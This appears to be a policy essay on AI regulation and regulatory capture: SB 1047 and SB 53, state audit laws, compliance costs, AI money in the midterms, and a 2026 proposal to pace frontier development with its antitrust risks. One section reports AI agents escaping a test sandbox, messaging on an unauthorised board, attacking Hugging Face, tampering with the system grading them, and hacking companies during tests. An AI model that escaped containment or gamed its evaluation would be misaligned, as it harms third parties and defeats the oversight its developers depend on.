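(2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 8 ≈ 0.44

In its letter of 21 August, Anthropic (2024) itself described the amended SB 1047 as about halfway between the original bill and its own version. The average gives all eight requests equal weight, but Anthropic cared most about the regulator and enforcement before harm. It got part of what it wanted on both.

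The evidence of company influence is stronger for SB 1047 than for the EU AI Act. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. He had an incentive to say so, since a frontier developer's approval would help the bill. But Anthropic had requested changes in writing three weeks earlier, and some of the amendments closely match those requests.

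Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain. This was weaker than the support it had promised if it got all the changes it wanted, but it had got only some of them.

The amended bill might have given Anthropic a small advantage by raising some rivals' costs. Anthropic already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, and it noted in the August letter that some companies still had none, so they would have had more to do. But the bill would not have been much of a barrier to entry, because a company that spends more than $100 million on training one model can afford to write a safety protocol.

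### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to the press releases *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. The first objection would be a reason to extend the bill to smaller models, but the veto left the large ones uncovered too.

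Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with people who said that California had no role in national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He also agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. OpenAI got the veto it wanted, but Newsom's stated reasons are little evidence that its letter persuaded him. Private lobbying may have mattered more, and a governor can have reasons that he doesn't put in a veto message. Newsom did mention that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

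His demand for empirical evidence is closer to an argument by Zoe Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress, who had written that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In another letter on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw substantial problems with the bill. Politicians can share an industry's view because it employs people in the places they represent.

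Casper and colleagues quote Newsom and Lofgren as examples of a common mistake. They argue that rejecting a disclosure rule for lack of evidence also prevents the evidence from appearing. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. The argument supports SB 1047's requirements for protocols, audits and incident reports. It gives weaker support to the liability rules, which would not have produced much information until something went wrong.

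### Safety as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge offer an explanation of how a company can talk a great deal about safety and still resist regulation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that software can reduce the burden of law. One way is avoidance, in which a company designs its technology so that an existing rule no longer applies. For example, a developer might train a model on synthetic data generated by another model, then argue that privacy law doesn't cover the data because it describes no real person. The other way is to influence future rules, which Wu associated mainly with lobbying. Yew and Judge claim that open-source releases, safety evaluations and alignment methods can also influence them.

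Their most interesting example is evaluations, the tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments such as "if the model can do this, we will take these precautions". They also call the science of evaluation "nascent" and conclude that binding rules would be premature. Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, often with the companies' money or cooperation, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land ahead of a larger fire to deprive it of fuel.

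They don't claim that the technologies protect no one, or that every company has this purpose. A test can detect a real danger and also be used to argue against a law.

Some of Yew and Judge's evidence is weaker than it looks. They begin by quoting Anthropic's letter of 21 August, which says the immaturity of the field "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The letter's next sentence says that immaturity is also a reason to push companies to invest in the science. Yew and Judge quote part of that sentence much later, but they don't mention that the whole passage comes from Anthropic's list of the bill's benefits. Anthropic's July letter would have supported their argument better, because in it the company used the field's immaturity to argue against a new regulator and against enforcement before harm occurs. OpenAI's 2022 white paper also fits their theory, since it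 offered the company's own safety measures as a reason not to classify its systems as high-risk.

Citing immature science does not prove bad faith, because the same fact can support opposite conclusions. Rules that fix today's tests in law could force companies to keep using them after better ones exist. A law can avoid this by requiring companies to have a protocol and be truthful about it, without specifying what it must contain. Anthropic proposed roughly this, which would have left the state with little power against a company that honestly published a weak protocol.

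### Favouring regulation and opposing a bill

The companies respond to the charge of hypocrisy by saying that one can favour regulation and still oppose a particular bill. OpenAI began its letter on SB 1047 by stating its support for federal regulation. In a later letter to Newsom, it again asked for consistent national rules, which it said would help start-ups and keep America ahead of China. This position is consistent, and a company that operates in fifty states has an ordinary reason to prefer one set of rules.

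A company's objection to a bill is more convincing when the company names a binding rule it would accept. Anthropic did so in detail, and later backed SB 53, a narrower Californian law. OpenAI's letter named three federal bills. As OpenAI described them, one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, one would widen access to research resources and one would train workers. None of that would require a frontier developer to make its models safer. Altman had called for licensing in 2023, but the letter doesn't mention it.

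OpenAI preferred a federal law to the state bill, but Congress seemed unlikely to pass one soon. Bengio and colleagues described Congress as gridlocked, and Anthropic told Newsom that it did not expect Congress to act in time. Whatever OpenAI intended, defeating the state bill meant having no such law for the time being.

If SB 1047 is a case of regulatory capture, the capture consisted of preventing rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted to avoid the bill's duties and did, but it is uncertain how much their opposition contributed to the veto, and people disagree about whether the bill would have served the public. Anthropic demonstrably helped to weaken the bill through amendments. But calling that capture would require showing that Anthropic knowingly made the bill worse for the public, and Hinton and Bengio were still calling for it to become law while the legislature was negotiating the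 changes.

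## Laws that companies supported: California's SB 53 and the state laws of 2026

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Anthropic had endorsed it before it passed. If David Sacks is right about regulatory capture, there should be evidence of it in SB 53 and in the state laws that followed in 2026.

### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

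SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory inside a big corporation qualifies as a large developer.

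The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists the duties. A large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
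- give staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company.

Smaller developers above the computing threshold have fewer duties. They must publish a short report with each new model, on matters such as its intended uses, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

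SB 53 does not require models to reach a particular level of safety. A company can comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

### Who wanted the law, and who narrowed it

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, all advocacy groups, sponsored SB 53. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists dozens of other supporters, including unions, the University of California, Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute. The last two have links to Moskovitz's and Tallinn's money, so some of the groups that Sacks suspects did openly campaign for the law. The opponents were mostly trade associations, including TechNet, the Business Software Alliance and the California Chamber of Commerce.

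The opponents' influence on the text is easier to see than Anthropic's. According to the Assembly committee, the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. The committee doesn't attribute each change to a particular group.

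Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments and four days before the Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 to 0 in May, so the endorsement can't explain why the bill was introduced or why the Senate supported it. The endorsement may have helped the bill win the final vote or the governor's approval, and Anthropic may have spoken to legislators privately before September.

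SB 53 gave Anthropic two things it had failed to get in SB 1047: 15 days to report most incidents, and no requirement for cloud companies to identify large customers. Anthropic may have influenced these terms, but Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the expert group he then appointed had also pushed the legislature towards a lighter law based on disclosure.

In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) also asked for changes it didn't get. It wanted developers to publish more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, a power the legislature had just removed.

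Anthropic said the law would formalise what it and other developers already did, and would create "a level playing field". It argued that competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back their safety work. This is a mild version of raising rivals' costs, since Anthropic wanted competitors to bear an expense it had already accepted. But Anthropic said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar policies, so the law would have cost its main rivals little extra.

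According to Bloomberg, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it" (cited in The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major company to publish a plan for complying with the law, according to *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025).

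### Audits in Illinois, New York and California

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, largely copies SB 53 and uses the same $500 million threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

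OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgements about safety without national standards, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The House still passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators opposed it, the Daily Herald reported.

New York's RAISE Act sets similar standards to California's but gives whistleblowers no protection. An earlier version had an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that it was dropped after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". WTTW News reports that New York still requires a single audit for developers that newly qualify, but both law firms say that its law requires none. If the centre's account is right,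 New York is more likely than California to be a case of capture by weak rules, because its legislature had already passed the stronger version.

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered people from auditing a company's compliance with state AI law. SB 813 lets the state designate better-qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires anyone to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that on 18 September Newsom brought some deadlines forward. He also asked experts whether such auditors should work inside frontier companies, and whether the state should verify a "kill switch" for those companies' models.

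OpenAI announced that it supported both bills on the day Newsom signed them, and asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In July, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list of registered supporters. The Business Software Alliance opposed the bills because it expected separate state standards to conflict.

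By then, Anthropic's own proposals went further than any of these laws. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei asked for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse), and the government could block a model that failed.

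### Sacks's charge and the replies

In October 2025 Jack Clark published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, that compared advanced AI to a mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine. He urged the public to force AI companies to release data about whatever worried people. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported.

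Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred a national standard and had backed SB 53 because Congress moved too slowly. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. A week later, Amodei added in a statement that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. That argument applies only to start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, not to those that train competing models.

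The second half of Sacks's charge is easier to check, and it looks wrong for SB 53. Wiener had been trying to regulate frontier models since early 2024, and Anthropic had refused to support SB 1047 as first written. The companies that fought SB 1047 also contributed to the later legislation, because the veto led to an expert group, and Wiener based his next bill on its report.

The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Sacks predicted that an AI regulator would create queues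 like those at the DMV, the state office that issues driving licences, and would handicap the United States against China.

Amodei replied that whether regulation helps or hurts competition depends on its content. He said Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, usually by exempting firms with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He conceded that big restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Restaurants are cheap to open, though, so they may be a poor guide to an industry in which a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

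### What compliance costs firms of different sizes

Suppose that complying with a law like SB 53 costs a company $5 million a year, whatever its size. Published estimates of companies' actual costs are hard to find, but the state's budget allows a rough comparison. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants for the law, or about $250,000 per post. At that rate, $5 million would pay for about 20 people.

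| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $100 million | 5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Without an exemption, the smallest firm's burden as a share of revenue would be a thousand times the largest firm's. Sacks describes this situation, and it would be a serious barrier to entry. The exemption removes nearly all of that burden. A firm with $20 million in revenue that trains a very large model with investors' money would still have to publish the short report. If the report cost $100,000, the firm would spend 0.5 percent of its revenue on it.

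The disadvantage moves to companies just above the threshold. The $600 million firm pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the $20 billion firm. The full cost also begins at once when a company crosses the threshold. A company that makes a 10 percent profit on its sales needs another $50 million of revenue to earn back the $5 million, so it would be slightly better off with sales of $499 million than of $540 million. But a company whose revenue triples every year would grow from $500 million to $550 million in about a month, and few such companies would slow down to avoid the cost.

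Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is near the threshold. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in the summer of 2026, and a $5 million cost would be less than 0.01 percent of that. The law would most burden a developer with one successful product and no rich parent company. Even for such a developer, the cost is modest, at 5 percent of a single $100 million training run.

The calculation leaves out delay, which could matter much more under the regulator that Amodei proposed in June 2026. If a developer spends $30 million a month and has to wait three months for permission to release its only model, the wait costs it $90 million, eighteen times the assumed cost of complying with SB 53. A larger company would spend more while it waited, but it could keep selling its previous models. Sacks's objection about queues is therefore reasonable when applied to Anthropic's later proposal,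 though it was a poor objection to the law that Anthropic had endorsed when he first made the charge. A high enough threshold would protect small firms from the queue too, but Anthropic's most likely challengers would be above it.

### Could the burden still reach small firms?

Legislators could lower the thresholds later. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must advise them every year on whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can do so. So far the revenue threshold has moved up, because opponents wanted it to. The computing threshold, by contrast, will become less exclusive even if nobody touches it. If the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year (another assumption), a training run that costs $100 million today will cost

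100 × 0.7^5 ≈ $17 million

in five years. Many more companies could then train a model of that size. Most would have only the lighter duties as long as the revenue threshold stayed where it was. That answers part of Dean Ball's worry that today's rules for the frontier will eventually cover small firms.

Customers and investors may also demand audits that the law doesn't require. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, though it doesn't decide the case. In Mondaq's article, lawyers who advise companies suggest that investors check whether an AI company has had an audit and ask questions if it hasn't. A start-up with $2 million in revenue could then feel obliged to buy one, which would cost 5 percent of its revenue at an assumed price of $100,000. SB 813 reduces the problem somewhat by directing the state to accept suitable earlier audits.

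Evidence of this indirect pressure comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. Concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of market shares and so rises when business shifts to the biggest firms. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

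The websites were the vendors' customers and had reason to fear liability for what a vendor did with personal data, so choosing a famous vendor may have seemed safer. A bank that needs an AI model could avoid a developer without an audit for the same reason.

But the overall change in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, and what remained was mainly among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The researchers also measured how many sites used each vendor, not how much revenue it earned. And the GDPR applies to small companies too, whereas the American AI laws exempt most small companies from the main duties.

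Effects on new products may last longer. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, examines 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the arrival of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, but nobody can tell in advance which obscure app will become popular. The study is a warning about laws without exemptions, but we can't use it to estimate how many AI developers SB 53 will discourage, because training a frontier model already costs so much more than making an app.

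### Who gains from an audit requirement

Auditors gain most directly, because a law that makes companies buy audits creates customers for them. The supporters of SB 813 included Eticas, which audits algorithms. Accountants also benefited from the California laws. While legislators were still planning a commission to set audit standards, one amendment gave a seat on it to a practising accountant representing the profession. In AB 1405 as signed, licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the requirements on independence and reporting.

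AB 1405 fits Stigler's picture of an industry that controls entry better than SB 53 does, because from 2029 it will be illegal to sell a compliance audit without registering. Registered auditors must document their procedures and keep their records for ten years, which a large accounting firm already does but a group of three researchers may not. The rules also have a public purpose, because an audit cannot be trusted if the auditor is incompetent or has a stake in the result. The law bars auditors with such conflicts of interest.

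The market for AI audits is still tiny. Trade groups that opposed AB 1405 called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and resources. If ten developers each bought one audit a year for $2 million, the Illinois law would create a market of only $20 million a year. Few firms would enter a market that small, and two or three auditors and a handful of developers might then depend heavily on each other. Voluntary audits may therefore matter more to auditors' business than legally required ones.

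An audit could also help developers in court and reassure their customers, much as the federal stamp helped the Chicago meat packers. But the Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company has complied with the law and followed its own framework, even if that framework is weak, so customers may mistake a pass for a finding that the model is safe.

Developers may also have influence over auditors who rely on them for money or equipment. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided the credits free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack, according to a report in the California State Senate's *In The News*. This case shows how much serious technical scrutiny can cost, even before salaries, though not that METR softened its conclusions. In June 2026,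 Anthropic suggested paying evaluators from government or pooled funds, which would let them criticise a developer without losing their income.

### Investors, Meta and Nvidia

Sacks's side of the argument has commercial interests too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars in AI start-ups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The firm also owns a large stake in OpenAI, and strict rules could reduce the value of both investments. Because OpenAI is one of the biggest incumbents, the firm's interests don't coincide with those of "little tech" companies competing against the incumbents.

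Meta announced $65 million for two committees working on state elections, with $20 million going to one in California and $45 million to the other. State laws affect Meta directly because its revenue is far above every threshold, regardless of the size of its AI division. Nvidia has no political committee of its own. It sells chips to almost every developer, so it has little reason to care which one wins, but it loses sales if rules slow down the training of large models.

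Their arguments may still be right, and an investor in start-ups may notice a burden on small firms that a legislator has overlooked.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

Both sides spent heavily on the congressional elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they act independently of the candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single national framework with light regulation. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), its founders copied the cryptocurrency industry's committee, Fairshake, which had built up a large fund in 2024 to reward friendly politicians and punish unfriendly ones. Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

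Public First wants stricter oversight and defends the states' right to legislate. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the summer of 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Some of its other donors are anonymous. Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself. Anthropic made its own donation on the condition that it not pay for election activity, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Intercept. The condition may matter less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the group's other work, the group can spend more of its remaining money on elections.

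Anthropic's $40 million is eight times the assumed yearly cost of SB 53 and about five hours of the company's revenue at its summer 2026 rate. Spending it to impose costs of $5 million a year on OpenAI and Google would be a strange investment. It would make more commercial sense as a way to obtain much stricter rules, or to win the trust of customers and recruits who worry about AI. The spending also fits a sincere wish for regulation, and the sum is too small for the company to tell from it which motive is right.

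The two companies' positions are less clearly opposed than those of the committees. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that OpenAI prefers federal regulation, but the company supported the laws in Illinois and California. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, though its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group. Anthropic supports state laws but has said since 2024 that it would prefer a national one.

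The totals for the election come from a Bloomberg report, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (two races undecided at the time) | 10 |
| Success rate | 85% | 59% |

The success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. Only about 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending went to competitive general-election races, according to the Intercept's analysis. Most of the direct spending went to primaries, where a little-known candidate can gain more from advertising.

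The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June, in which Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act as a state legislator, ran for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic branch spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. He lost by 35 percent to 39, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The margin was small enough that local loyalties or a single endorsement could have decided the race, and nobody knows how Bores would have done if both committees had spent nothing.

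His defeat may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. The defeat mobilised people who worry about AI safety, and Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. By November, AI money had become a liability for candidates. In a Data for Progress survey of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three quarters said they would be less inclined to support a candidate who had help from an AI committee. People often misjudge what would change their vote, but politicians read such surveys. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks largely withdrew from general elections.

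Two committees close to the industry also spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in conservative South Carolina. The Republicans Public First backed did badly too, while the Democrats it backed did better, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. This suggests that the national swing to the Democrats explains more of the results than either committee's money does.

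Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Blocking a law is easier than passing one, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a committee that wants few rules needs fewer allies in Congress than one that wants many. But Leading the Future mainly wants a national law that would override state laws, and for that it needs a majority. Scott Wiener, who won a House seat with $3 million of help from Public First, will vote on any such law.

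## The call of September 2026 to slow frontier development

The state laws of 2025 and 2026 require companies to make disclosures and carry out checks, but none limits how fast a company may improve its models. Dario Amodei asked for such a limit in an essay on 12 September 2026. The essay revived the charge of regulatory capture and raised a new legal problem, because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law.

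### The incidents and the letter of July

In July 2026 OpenAI switched off some of its models' safeguards to test how well they could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and they also tried to tamper with the system that was grading them.

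According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. On 30 July Anthropic admitted that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

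Late that month, more than 1,100 people signed a letter in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately "pacing" AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed it, according to The AI Daily Brief. The signatories wrote that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of them "don't want a pause" and only wanted the option of slowing down later.

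Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by carrying on while the others slow, so all of them carry on. A binding agreement would solve the problem, which is why the debate soon turned to whether the companies could legally make one.

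### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for acting now. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he didn't explain how he arrived at this forecast. The objection is fair, though Amodei presented the forecast only as a worry.

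He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside testers such as METR, lasting and employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
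3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. For the second, according to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies could limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged in a footnote that some of this would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver, which would give competitors legal permission to coordinate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid.

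In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By September 2026, he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also wanted to keep China from using that time to overtake. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists tighter controls on chip exports, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

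### What the other companies and governments did

Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. However, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk didn't commit his company to anything.

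On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, so the cooperation began before the essay. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because Amodei thought that limits on pace might need a waiver, and the talks appear to concern cooperation on safety and not a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

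President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, wrote that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept the promise to give evaluators employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect and such access is expensive and annoying to provide.

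Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, doubts that even full access would achieve much. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors inside large banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors matter only because the government can punish the bank. A voluntary evaluator can report a problem but can't fine the company or stop a training run. Evaluators can therefore help check whether companies keep a promise to slow down, but they can do little to enforce it.

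### Why an agreement to slow down resembles a cartel

In a textbook cartel, companies agree to produce less so they can charge more. AI companies that slowed down together wouldn't necessarily sell less, but they would improve their products more slowly, and improvement is much of what they compete on. Customers would wait longer for better models, and a company would have less reason to cut the price of its current model if it knew no competitor would soon release a better one.

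American courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Under the "rule of reason", a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Some agreements, including price-fixing and bare restrictions on output, are illegal "per se", which means a court condemns them without examining their effects. Holland & Knight warns that a good safety justification probably wouldn't save an agreement that a court saw as a bare restriction on output.

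The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1978. An association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because exceptions for every dangerous product would amount to repealing the law. Anyone who thinks that competition itself makes AI dangerous therefore has a stronger case to make to Congress than to a court.

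How a court would judge an agreement depends heavily on its wording and content. Holland & Knight expects a court to treat companies that invest jointly in safety research and each set their own timetables more favorably than companies that promise to slow down together. An existing law on joint research gives companies only partial protection.

On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer to slow down and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that the companies knew of the legal risk, citing Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one.

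The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, which may be its main weakness. Companies can agree in public that their industry should slow down without agreeing on a limit, and the only specific promise that OpenAI matched was to let in evaluators, which doesn't restrict output. But the lawsuit shows why company lawyers might advise against even a modest conversation about pace.

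### The Banks–Schiff proposal and the case for guidance

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data from them. For example, Anthropic could tell OpenAI how its agents got out of a test, but the two companies still wouldn't be allowed to agree on how much computing power to use next year. Lehane thinks companies don't need a waiver for the kind of cooperation the proposal covers, and it leaves out the limits on pace for which Amodei wanted one.

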